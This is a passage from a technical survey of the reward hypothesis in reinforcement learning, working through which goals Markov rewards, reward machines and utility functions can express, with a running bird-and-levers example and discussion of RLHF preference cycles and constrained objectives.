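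Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers r and γ from an agent's preferences, using only histories that contain a single transition or the same transition twice. It sorts these histories, then computes each one's utility by finding the gamble between the best and the worst that the agent considers equally good. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t) and u(t) = r(t), the discount γ(t) is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, which for seeds is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. This formula is undefined when u(t) = 0, as with an empty press, so that case needs a different comparison. The bird is indifferent between "none, seeds" and "seeds", so γ(none) = 1.

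### Neighbouring axioms

Silviu Pitis had already defended a discount that varies with circumstances in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), arguing that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference that we might consider rational. Pitis added conditions to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and applied them to pairs of a state and a policy, where a state describes the agent's situation. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach an equivalent result with finite histories and a single extra axiom, memorylessness, under which t·A is at least as good as t·B if and only if A is at least as good as B.

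Their proof uses the fact that two expected utilities that rank lotteries the same way can differ only by a positive scale factor and a shift. By memorylessness, u(A) and u(t·A) rank all lotteries A that can follow t in the same way, so u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), where r(t) is the shift and m(t) is the scale factor. Here m(t) can be any positive number, even one above 1. For example, the bird gives utilities of 0, 0.2 and 1 to no helpings, one and two, so its second helping adds four times as much utility as its first. Memorylessness allows this with m(seeds) = 4, but Bowling and colleagues require m(t) to be at most 1.

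Bowling and colleagues state that their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may take any non-negative value. Their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, though, and the two conditions are not equivalent when γ(t) is zero. For example, a bird that wants only its first seeds prefers seeds to no seeds, but is indifferent between them once it has had seeds. Its preferences satisfy temporal γ-indifference but violate memorylessness.

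Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also study two stronger axioms. Additivity forces every multiplier to equal 1, which leaves a plain sum of rewards. Under path-obliviousness, the agent cares only about where a history starts and ends, as in chess, where the final position decides the result. A gymnast's goal violates this axiom because the whole performance counts. A path-oblivious utility always equals the value of some function φ at the end of the history minus its value at the start.

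| Axiom added to the basic four | Form of the utility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0 | each helping is worth four times the last |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with 0 ≤ γ(t) ≤ 1 | only the first helping counts |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | every helping counts equally |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) | only the final position counts |

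### Tasks defined by behaviour

A designer may find it easier to say how an agent should behave than to rank lotteries over histories. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether Markov rewards can express tasks of that kind. They assume that the agent sees the state of its environment, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Policies are deterministic and pick one action for each state. A task takes one of three forms:

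- a set of acceptable policies;
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

The third form, an ordering of trajectories, can express a preference for reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them have the highest possible expected return from the starting state and every other policy has less. It expresses an ordering of policies if their expected returns follow that order, and an ordering of trajectories if their discounted sums of reward do.

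Abel and colleagues prove that for each form of task, there is an environment and a task of that form that no Markov reward expresses. For example, suppose a lamp alternates between red and green whatever the bird does, and the designer wants two levers to wear evenly, so the bird should press a different lever in each light. It may press left for red and right for green, or the reverse, but not the same lever in both lights.

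Let D(red) and D(green) be the discounted number of presses that the bird makes in each light. These are the same for every policy, because the bird has no influence on the lamp. Write V(LR) for the expected return of pressing left in red and right in green, and similarly for the other three policies. Then

V(LR) = D(red) r(red, left) + D(green) r(green, right),
V(RL) = D(red) r(red, right) + D(green) r(green, left).

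Adding these two lines gives all four possible terms, and so does adding V(LL) and V(RR). Hence

V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR).

If both mixed policies were strictly better than both uniform ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses the task. The same sum shows that no Markov reward expresses the corresponding ordering of policies or, over two presses, the ordering of trajectories.

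The result also holds if the bird's presses affect the lamp, but the argument is different. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state must improve it. Changing one action of LR or RL produces LL or RR. If those are worse, LR and RL are both optimal, so both levers are optimal in both lights. But then LL and RR are optimal too, which contradicts the assumption that they are worse. Abel and colleagues note that changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't help.

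Abel and Ho overstate the theorem when they informally say that every such environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. With one state and three levers, the designer can express any set of acceptable levers by rewarding only those levers.

### How many tasks can a Markov reward express?

The lamp example generalizes. A policy is optimal when it takes an optimal action in every state it reaches. If every policy reaches every state, the set of optimal policies therefore depends only on which actions are optimal in each state. The designer can make any non-empty set of actions optimal in a state by giving those actions a reward of 0 and the rest a reward of −1. With two states and two actions, each state has three possible sets of optimal actions, so 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 non-empty sets of policies are expressible.

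The share falls quickly in larger environments. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets of policies. Each state has seven possible menus, so only 7⁴ = 2,401 of those sets are expressible. The share is higher for small sets. Every set containing just one policy is expressible, as are 324 of the 3,240 pairs (10%), those whose policies differ in exactly one state.

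Abel and colleagues ran experiments mostly with environments of this size and a discount factor of 0.95. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and tested whether some reward expressed each set. In nearly all cases, no reward could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the sets grew and as the policies within a set became more different from one another, though they caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

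They also tried a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. More sets passed, and in the lamp example the count rises from 9 of 15 to 13. For instance, a reward for pressing left gives the other three policies higher returns than "always right". The two sets that still fail are the pair of mixed policies and the pair of uniform ones.

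A strict ordering of all four policies is harder to represent. In the lamp example, the average of the two mixed policies' returns equals the average of the two uniform policies' returns, so one pair must lie between the members of the other, which leaves 8 of the 24 possible orderings. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined a case in which actions do affect the state. The agent starts in either of two states with equal probability, each action takes it to one of the two states, and the discount factor is 0.5. They found that rewards can represent 12 of the 24 orderings.

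The number 12 can be worked out by hand. Two of the policies always head for the same state, one stays wherever it starts, and one switches at every step. Counting discounted visits gives

V(head for 0) + V(head for 1) = 1.5 V(stay) + 0.5 V(switch).

The average return of the two heading policies is therefore three quarters of the way from the return of switching to that of staying. Suppose staying beats switching. Then either both heading policies fall between the two, or one is above staying and the other is between staying and switching or below switching. The other three arrangements would make the average too high or too low. So three of the six arrangements are possible, and the same holds if switching beats staying. Either heading policy can be the better one, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible orderings.

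### Testing a task

Abel and colleagues show how to test whether a given task is expressible. A policy's expected return is a sum of the unknown rewards, each weighted by the policy's discounted visits to that state and action, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. They then use linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, to look for rewards that satisfy all of them with some positive margin ε. In the lamp example, the rewards must make V(LR) and V(RL) equal and at least ε above both V(LL) and V(RR). Together with the equation for the sums, this implies ε ≤ 0, so no such rewards exist.

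Acceptable policies need to be compared only with their unacceptable neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in a single state. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, a chain of single-state improvements would lead to it from an acceptable one, and the chain would have to pass through such a neighbour. Comparing each acceptable policy with every unacceptable one could take far too long, since the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With four states and three actions, each policy has 80 other policies to be compared with, but only 8 of them are neighbours.

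The test takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. For an ordering, though, that size includes the list of policies to be ranked, which can be exponentially long. The polynomial running time also depends on letting rewards take any numerical value. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a reward fits a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

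Abel and colleagues also used the test to design a reward for a 4 × 3 grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent's moves sometimes slip sideways. They wanted the agent to learn either of two policies that are very cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of those policies with the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it still fell slightly short of them at the end. The comparison is fair if the designer wants exactly those two policies, but the usual reward sets a different task, and the experiment does not show that this task is worse.

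A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which the same action keeps the agent where it is in the first and moves it away in the second. The designer wants the agent to take that action in one state and the other action in the other state. A reward on states alone can produce this behavior in either environment by favoring the state where the agent should stay, but that state differs between the two, so no single reward on states works in both. A reward on actions would work in both, since it could be attached directly to the desired actions.

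### Is the reward at fault?

Bowling and colleagues trace the impossible tasks to two sources. In some, the designer prefers one policy to another although they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so the preference is not about outcomes. The lamp task does express a preference about outcomes, but that preference violates temporal γ-indifference. Pressing right in green is better than pressing left if the agent pressed left in red, but worse if it pressed right in red. The first press reverses the later preference, which a non-negative multiplier cannot do.

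They also question whether a task defined by naming the right policies is a goal in the usual sense. McCarthy's definition of intelligence assumes that achieving a goal takes computation, but a designer who can name the right policies has already done most of that computation. Orderings of trajectories are less open to this objection because they concern what happens and leave the agent to work out how to bring it about. The lamp task can also be stated as an ordering of trajectories, but rewards for single steps can't express that version either.

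Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that a Markov reward can always make any one deterministic policy optimal. In practice, then, the designer could reward pulling left for red and right for green, which would wear the levers evenly. But that reward would rank the reverse policy, which is equally good, below both uniform policies. That would matter if the first policy became impossible, say because the left lever jammed whenever the light was red.

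A designer can also use several rewards at once. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards characterises it. For the lamp, the designer could count left presses with one reward and right presses with another, and require a minimum of each.

### Adding memory to the state

The remaining repair keeps a single reward and changes how the agent's state is defined. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using their test to detect when a state description lacks information the task requires. For the lamp, the missing information is which lever the bird pressed last. If the state includes it, the designer can give a reward of 1 each time the bird switches levers and 0 each time it repeats one. Both mixed policies then earn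 1 on every press after the first, and both uniform policies earn nothing.

A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this systematically. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them according to what happens in the environment. Its current internal state determines which reward function applies. For the lamp it needs three internal states: "no press yet", "last press left" and "last press right". For the sofa it needs two, "has not been to the toilet" and "has been". The reward is Markov in pairs of an original state and a machine state, though not in the original states alone.

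*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formalizes this gain. In an environment much like the lamp, with two alternating states and two actions, reward machines can induce an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot. Abel and colleagues' 2022 follow-up, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, uses a similar device, a "reward bundle", and shows that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves their counterexample. Bowling and colleagues include such devices in their theorem by letting the designer's observations contain the machine's state. Temporal γ-indifference then only has to hold for histories that record that state.

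With the extra memory, the bird has more values to learn. When it treated the lamp as having two states, it had to learn the value of two levers in each, or four values in total. Including the last press raises this to five states and ten values. There are five states rather than six because the machine can be in "no press yet" only at the start. In general, a machine with k states can multiply the number of situations by k, and experience in one situation does not automatically carry over to the others. An agent that knows how the machine works can avoid some of this extra learning, because after a single press it can calculate what the reward would have been in every machine state.

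Hiding the machine from the agent makes learning even harder. A bird that sees only the lamp would find that pressing left in green light sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, and would have to work out from its own history that the reward also depends on its previous press.

At the extreme, the state could include the whole history, which makes every reward Markov. A bird with three levers and two observations has 6ⁿ possible histories of length n, or about 60 million after ten presses, and it never visits the same one twice in its lifetime. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A reward machine avoids this growth when a task depends on a few facts about the past, and Abel and Ho note that dynamic programming, the usual way of computing values step by step, still works. But a bird that wants a prime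 number of helpings must keep an exact count, and if there is no limit on how many helpings it may get, no machine with finitely many states can do that.

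## Which preferences can no reward express, and can an agent still act on them?

Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot express a preference that breaks one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent may still be able to act sensibly on one, depending on which axiom the preference breaks and how.

### Values that resist comparison

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but it doesn't allow the agent to lack a view on how they compare. As an example of lacking a view, Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on incomparable virtues such as justice and mercy.

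A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from having no view. Suppose a designer wants a bird to eat and to sing, but has no view on how many songs a helping of seeds is worth. Policy A leads to two helpings and ten songs, and policy B to one helping and twenty songs. If the designer were indifferent between them, adding one song to A would make it better than B. A designer with no view may still prefer neither policy after that change. No reward can represent this lack of a view, because any reward gives each policy a number, and the two numbers either rank one policy above the other or make them equal.

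Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. A simple model of incomplete preferences uses several utility functions and ranks one lottery above another only when all of them agree. The designer can then reject any policy that another policy beats on every utility function. A reward with a fixed exchange rate, say ten songs per helping, always selects one of the remaining policies. It can therefore produce acceptable behaviour, though it also ranks pairs that the designer would leave unranked.

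Making one choice at a time is riskier. Suppose the bird starts with policy A plus one extra song, swaps it for B, and later swaps B for A. The designer doesn't object to either swap, but the bird ends up with one song fewer than it started with. It can avoid this by choosing a whole policy at the start and keeping to it, or by remembering which policies it gave up and refusing any that is worse than one of them.

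### Cycles in pooled comparisons

A group's preferences can run in a circle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the eighteenth century.

The paradox matters for chatbots because developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, many people compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a single reward r to the pooled results. The usual model says that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

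1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))),

so the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through a case in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 2/3. The odds are 2 to 1, so each comparison calls for a difference of log 2, or about 0.69. The three differences must add up to 0 for any reward, because each answer's reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The data require a sum of 3 log 2, or about 2.08. No reward fits, and the best compromise gives all three answers the same reward.

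A reward model usually scores a description of the answer, made of features that another network has extracted. A coarse description can hide the cycle. If it does not distinguish X from Z, the model must give them the same reward. Y beats Z two thirds of the time and loses to X just as often, so it appears to tie with the pair. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's avoidable error is the sum of two parts, one from distinctions that the description loses and one from comparisons that no reward can fit. Under a mild assumption, a finer description lowers their bound on the first part and raises their bound on the second. Distinguishing X from Z does not reduce the total error, because the best reward gives all three answers the same score either way. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

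A group's comparisons can also fail to fit a reward when its majority preferences contain no cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that an exact fit exists if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Uneven attention alone can break this condition. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but people notice the gap between B and C far more easily than the other gaps. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. The majority prefers the option with the higher true reward in every pair, but the sum around the cycle is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. The fitted rewards are about 2.67ε for A, 3.33ε for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first instead of A.

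Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, and found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would produce. No reward function can therefore exactly fit the strengths of the group's preferences. The majority preferences may not form a cycle, though, because uneven attention could have the same effect.

When the majorities form a cycle, no single answer is best, because for each answer there is another that two thirds of people prefer. An agent can still act by choosing at random. If it gives X, Y and Z a probability of 1/3 each, its answer beats any fixed answer half the time. Some recent methods look for a random choice of this kind, called a von Neumann winner, instead of fitting a reward.

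### Goals in strict order of priority

Suppose a bird cares first about its chance of surviving a neighbourhood cat, and considers its expected number of helpings of food only when two policies give it exactly the same chance of survival. Colaço Carr and colleagues call this a tie-breaking criterion and prove that it satisfies every axiom except continuity. The bird prefers surviving with two helpings to surviving with one, and prefers either to being caught. Continuity requires some gamble between surviving with two helpings and being caught to be exactly as good as surviving with one helping for certain. But a gamble with any chance of being caught is worse, and a gamble with no such chance is better because it guarantees two helpings. Continuity therefore fails, so no reward can express the preference.

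Independence does hold, because mixing the same lottery into two others shrinks their differences in survival and in helpings by the same factor, so the agent still ranks the two in the same order. In 1953 Melvin Hausner generalised the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem by dropping continuity. In his version, each lottery's utility is a list of numbers, and the agent compares these lists in lexicographic order.

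In any one environment with a fixed number of steps, a reward can approximate this preference as closely as the designer needs. Suppose no policy brings more than ten helpings, and any two policies that differ in their chance of survival differ by at least 0.001. A utility of 20,000 for surviving plus 1 for each helping then ranks all the policies correctly, because the smallest difference in survival is worth 20 and helpings add at most 10. The same utility fails in an environment where the chances differ by one in a million, because that difference is worth only 0.02. A larger weight on survival would fix this, but no weight is large enough for every environment.

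The strict ordering has a practical drawback. The bird considers food only when two options carry exactly the same risk of being caught, which is rare when risks can differ by tiny amounts. It would therefore give up nearly all its food to make the cat one billionth less likely to catch it.

### Limits on expected cost

Designers often want an agent to do as well as possible at one thing while keeping something else within a limit. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent chooses between L and R twice, which gives four possible histories:

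| History | Main reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent should maximise its expected main reward while keeping its expected safety score at or above 0. Any lottery that meets this limit is better than any that does not.

Let A be an even gamble on RL and RR, and let B be LL for certain. A has an expected safety score of 0 and B has −1, so A is better. Now mix each of them equally with RR:

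| Lottery | Expected main reward | Expected safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 |

Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one that contains B has the higher main reward. The preference has reversed, which independence forbids.

Continuity fails too. Bowling and colleagues use the wrong pair of lotteries to show this, but the same table has a correct example. The agent prefers A to RR, because both meet the limit and A has the higher main reward, and it prefers RR to LL, because LL breaks the limit. Continuity requires some mixture of A and LL to be exactly as good as RR. But A only just meets the limit, so a mixture with any chance of LL breaks it and is worse than RR. With no chance of LL, the mixture is A, which is better than RR.

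The highest expected main reward an agent can get within the limit is 0.5, and it has to randomise to get it, for example by choosing R first and then tossing a coin. Without randomising, only RR meets the limit, and its main reward is 0. Combining the two scores into one reward, by adding half the safety score to the main reward, does not enforce the limit. LL, RL and RR are then worth 0.5 each and LR is worth −0.5, so the coin toss is optimal, but so is LL, which breaks the limit.

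*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains why this happens in general. In a fully observed environment with finitely many states and actions, a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy falls short of the constrained optimum, a combined reward that makes the right policy optimal must also make wrong ones optimal. The agent would then need something other than the reward to choose the right one.

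In Szepesvári's own example, an agent starts in one of two rooms, and only the first step counts. In the right-hand room, it always receives a main reward of 1 and a safety score of 1. In the left-hand room, it can stay and receive 0 on both, or move right for a main reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. The expected safety score must again be at least 0. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, its best policy there is to move with probability 0.25. If it starts on the left with probability 0.6, it should move with probability 2/3. So its best policy in the left-hand room depends on how likely it was to start in the right-hand room.

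Bowling and colleagues consider this a serious fault. They propose sequential consistency, an axiom weaker than independence, which requires that the best way to continue from a history not depend on other histories that could have happened but did not. They find this axiom much harder to reject than independence, and limits on expected cost violate it.

These limits are nevertheless easy to work with. Szepesvári shows that if all the scores share one discount factor, the policies that meet the limits correspond to the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, so linear programming can find the best one. The problem is harder if the policy must not randomise, because even deciding whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard. Designers may still want one, because a random choice can be hard to justify to a customer or a passenger.

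### Penalties for risk

An agent can dislike risk and still satisfy all the axioms, as when a bird prefers one certain helping of food to an even chance of none or two. But its preferences can violate the axioms if it judges a whole lottery by how spread out the results are.

Suppose a bird scores each lottery by its expected number of helpings minus the variance. Two certain helpings score 2, and no helpings score 0. A gamble with a 25% chance of two helpings and a 75% chance of none has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so it scores −0.25. The bird would therefore choose no helpings over the gamble, even though it prefers two helpings to none. The independence axiom rules this out, because the gamble only moves 25% of the probability from no helpings to two.

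Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty for variance is large enough, the agent should choose whichever number it did not receive, so that its total is always 1. They attribute this problem to missing memory. A reward that depends on the first number can produce the right behaviour in this environment, but it cannot express the preference between lotteries, which still violates the independence axiom.

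### Seeking surprise and matching a distribution

A reward can express some goals that mention probabilities but not others. It can express the goal of the knowledge-seeking bird, which values a history at minus the probability it gave that history beforehand. The bird's average score for lever 1 was −(0.9² + 0.1²). Despite the squares, this goal is linear in the probabilities of the histories, because only one factor in each square is the chance that the history occurs. The other comes from the bird's initial beliefs, which set the value of getting seeds from lever 1 at −0.9. If the lever jammed and released seeds only half the time, while the bird's initial beliefs stayed the same, the average score would be 0.5 × (−0.9) + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.5. Once the initial beliefs are fixed, each history has a fixed utility, and the change in utility at each step is a reward. Wyeth and Hutter therefore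 count Orseau's agents among those their theory covers.

Now suppose the designer wants the bird's next observation to be seeds with probability exactly 0.7. Some accounts of active inference, a theory of how brains and other agents work, describe goals of this form, in which the agent tries to make its observations follow a preferred distribution. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

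P(seeds) log(P(seeds)/0.7) + P(none) log(P(none)/0.3),

where P is the distribution that the policy produces. It is 0 for a perfect match and positive otherwise.

| Policy | Chance of seeds | Average log target probability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 | 0.9 | −0.44 | 0.12 |
| Lever 2 | 0.5 | −0.78 | 0.09 |
| Even chance of lever 1 or 2 | 0.7 | −0.61 | 0 |

The even mixture is strictly better than either lever alone. No reward can express that, because a mixture's expected return always lies between the returns of its parts. If the designer uses the logarithm of the target probability as a reward, the bird presses lever 1 every time and gets seeds too often, as the column of averages shows. The missing term is the entropy of P, which measures how spread out the distribution is and is not linear in P.

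Machine learning designers sometimes have similar goals, such as getting an agent to visit all parts of its environment equally often or to copy the distribution of an expert's behaviour. One way to pursue these goals is to keep revising the reward as the agent's behaviour changes, lowering it for whatever has become too common. Each version is an ordinary reward function, but none of them expresses the goal.

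The designer may instead want seeds on about 70% of the presses within one long history. A utility function can score that share directly, because it is a property of a single history. Over many presses, the two goals can lead to almost the same behaviour, though only the second satisfies independence.

### When is a best policy guaranteed?

Colaço Carr and colleagues ask what properties a preference must have for an agent to act on it. Their framework, the Direct Preference Process, consists of finite sets of observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment that may depend on the entire past, and a preference between lotteries over complete histories. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, it leads to a lottery at least as good as the one any other policy would lead to from there.

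A preference can be complete and transitive and still have no optimal policy. The proof uses a preference much like this one. Before its first press, a bird wants to press lever 2 as rarely as possible on later steps. If the first press happens to bring seeds, it then wants to press lever 2 as often as possible. Every lottery has a place in the ranking, but no policy is best both before the first press and after it.

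The missing condition is consistency, which is one half of the independence axiom. It requires that if A is at least as good as B, then for every C, a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C. Mixing can therefore turn a strict preference into indifference but cannot reverse it. The theorem is that if a preference is complete, transitive and consistent, some deterministic policy is optimal.

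The proof works backwards from the last step.

1. With one step left, each action leads to a known lottery. There are finitely many actions, so completeness and transitivity guarantee a best one.
2. With two steps left, each action leads to a mixture of the lotteries that follow the possible observations. Replace each of those lotteries with the best one available after that observation. By consistency, no replacement makes the mixture worse.
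3. The agent can now compare its actions on the assumption that it will continue in the best way, and pick the best. Randomising over actions would only mix this lottery with others that are no better, so by consistency it cannot help.
4. The same argument applies with three steps left, and so on back to the start.

The proof also shows that a policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, following the policy is at least as good as taking any one action and following the policy afterwards. When a reward expresses the preference, this test becomes the Bellman equation, the standard equation for computing values in reinforcement learning. This recursive test therefore needs only an ordering, though numbers are convenient.

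Their main example of a preference with optimal policies but no reward involves an unacceptable risk. The designer names a set of disastrous histories. The agent ranks lotteries with no chance of disaster by their expected utility, places all of them above every lottery with some chance of disaster, and ranks the rest only by their chance of disaster. Suppose a bird's disaster is being caught by a cat. The bird prefers two certain helpings of food to one, but if both options also carry a 10% chance of being caught, it is indifferent between them. Mixing the same risk into both options has turned a strict preference into indifference, which consistency allows but independence does not. Continuity also fails, for the same reason as with strict priorities.

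A small example illustrates the recursion. The bird can go to a roof, where it can safely get one helping, or to a garden, where it will see a cat with probability 0.5. It can safely take two helpings in the garden if there is no cat. If there is a cat, it can either take two helpings at a 20% risk of being caught or fly off with none.

If there is a cat in the garden, the bird does best to fly off, because any risk of being caught is worse than no risk. If there is no cat, it does best to eat two helpings. Going to the garden is therefore as good as an even gamble between no helpings and two, with no risk of being caught. If no helpings has a utility of 0 and two has a utility of 1, the gamble has a utility of 0.5, so a bird that gives one helping 0.8 goes to the roof, while a bird that gives it 0.2 goes to the garden.

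The same condition separates the other preferences that no reward can express:

| Preference | Axioms it breaks | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparable values | Completeness | No |
| Majorities that form a cycle | Transitivity | No |
| Strict order of priority | Continuity | Yes |
| Unacceptable risk | Independence, continuity | Yes |
| Limit on expected cost | Independence, continuity | No |
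| Penalty for variance | Independence | No |
| Matching a target distribution | Independence | No |

When the theorem does not apply, the agent may still have a plan that is best when judged from the start. In Szepesvári's example, the best plan under a limit on expected cost has the agent move right a quarter of the time when it is in the left-hand room. But if the agent applies the limit afresh once it is in that room, it should always stay, because any chance of moving right would make its expected safety score negative. The agent therefore has to commit to the original plan to get its benefit.

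The theorem guarantees that a best policy exists, but not that an agent can learn it. An agent with a reward can estimate a policy's return by averaging over sample histories. An agent that tries to avoid an unacceptable risk must know whether the chance of disaster is exactly zero, and no finite number of safe trials can establish that. If every available policy carries even a tiny chance of disaster, such an agent ignores its utility function. If an agent remembers only some features of its history, an optimal policy exists only if histories of the same length that look alike to the agent share an optimal action.

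### Preferences over endless histories

Backward induction needs a last step, so for agents that never stop, Wyeth and Hutter rely instead on their requirement that the utility function be continuous. They show that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. A discounted sum of bounded rewards, for example, is continuous because the rewards after step n can add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward.

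Some policy reaches the highest possible expected utility because the set of policies is compact. There is a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach that level. Since there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies share the same first action. Of those, infinitely many respond the same way to every possible first observation, and so on for each later step. These shared choices define a single policy that matches members of the sequence for more and more steps. By continuity, this policy reaches the highest level.

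Without continuity, a sequence of policies can keep improving yet converge to one that is not optimal. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes a certain action. Waiting until step 10 earns 0.9 and waiting until step 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step. But policies that wait longer and longer converge to one that waits forever and earns nothing, so no policy is optimal. The agent can still get as close to 1 as it likes by choosing a late enough step in advance.

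Goals about what happens "in the limit" are prone to the same problem, because no finite part of a history determines whether the agent has achieved them. Continuity is sufficient for an optimal policy, but it isn't necessary, because some of these goals still have one. For example, a bird that only wants to press lever 1 infinitely often can press it every time. But if the bird also wants to keep its discounted number of presses of lever 1 as low as possible, no policy is optimal, because it can always do better by starting later and pressing less often, yet it fails completely if it never starts.

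### Are the axioms too strict?

Defenders of scalar reward have two main replies to these examples. One is that preferences that break the axioms are irrational and so do not count as goals in the relevant sense. Bowling and colleagues claim only that the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the axioms. They accept the evidence from psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people's choices often depart from expected utility. But the hypothesis is about what people want, and someone can pursue a coherent goal badly.

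The other reply is that the designer has described the outcomes too narrowly. Suppose a city runs 1,000 buses and limits their average emissions. For a single bus, this looks like a limit on expected emissions, which violates independence. But the fleet's average is a fact about what happened, so a utility function over the fleet's combined history can penalise a breach directly. This also weakens the complaint that a limit makes behaviour depend on events that did not happen, since the other buses' emissions actually occur. However, the reward now depends on the records of all 1,000 buses, which no single bus can see.

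A wider description does not help with incomparable values or strict priorities, because the difficulty is in how the agent weighs outcomes. These cases are the critics' strongest. A strict order of priority is complete, transitive and consistent, and over a fixed number of steps it always has an optimal policy, so it is hard to call it incoherent. A defender can still call it unwise, since an agent following it would give up any amount of the lesser good for the slightest gain in the greater. Examples like this support the call in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* to relax the reward hypothesis. Colaço Carr and colleagues similarly object that existing guarantees for learning from human comparisons assume some reward lies behind the comparisons, which they consider unrealistic and hard to check.

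Other objections concern goals that are not preferences over histories. For example, a designer may tell a robot to always keep open a way back to where it started. Whether the robot has obeyed depends on what it could do, but a history records only what happened. The same history can occur whether or not the door behind the robot has locked, so no reward computed from the history alone can be right in both cases.

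Advocates of learning with several rewards also make a practical argument that would hold even if every goal satisfied the axioms. If a designer combines safety, speed and energy use into one number and later changes their weights, an agent that has learned only the combined value must learn again. But if the agent has kept a separate estimate for each, it can recompute the total for any policy it has already evaluated.

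## Can a reward computed from observations capture concern for what is not observed?

Parents care about their children even when they can't see them. A goal based only on what an agent experiences seems to leave out this kind of concern, though much of ordinary life depends on it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a charity that fights malaria in Africa. She will usually not see whether her money saved anyone.

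Suppose a robot is minding a child and can either shut the garden gate or leave it open. Shutting the gate raises the chance that the child stays safe from 0.5 to 0.9, but the robot's camera faces a blank wall, so the robot observes the same thing either way. A reward r(o) therefore has the same value whether or not the robot shuts the gate. Letting the reward depend on the whole sequence of observations doesn't help, because the two sequences are identical. So no reward on observations alone can make the robot prefer to shut the gate.

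### Rewarding the expected state of the world

The standard reply is to let the reward depend on the robot's actions as well. Let sₜ be the hidden state of the world after step t, and let R(sₜ) be the reward the designer would give for that state if it were visible. Here R is 1 if the child is safe and 0 otherwise. Fix a prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and of how states change and produce observations. Then define the reward for a history as the expected value of R given that history:

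R̃(hₜ) = E[R(sₜ) | hₜ].

The claim is that R and R̃ give every policy the same expected return. The proof takes three steps.

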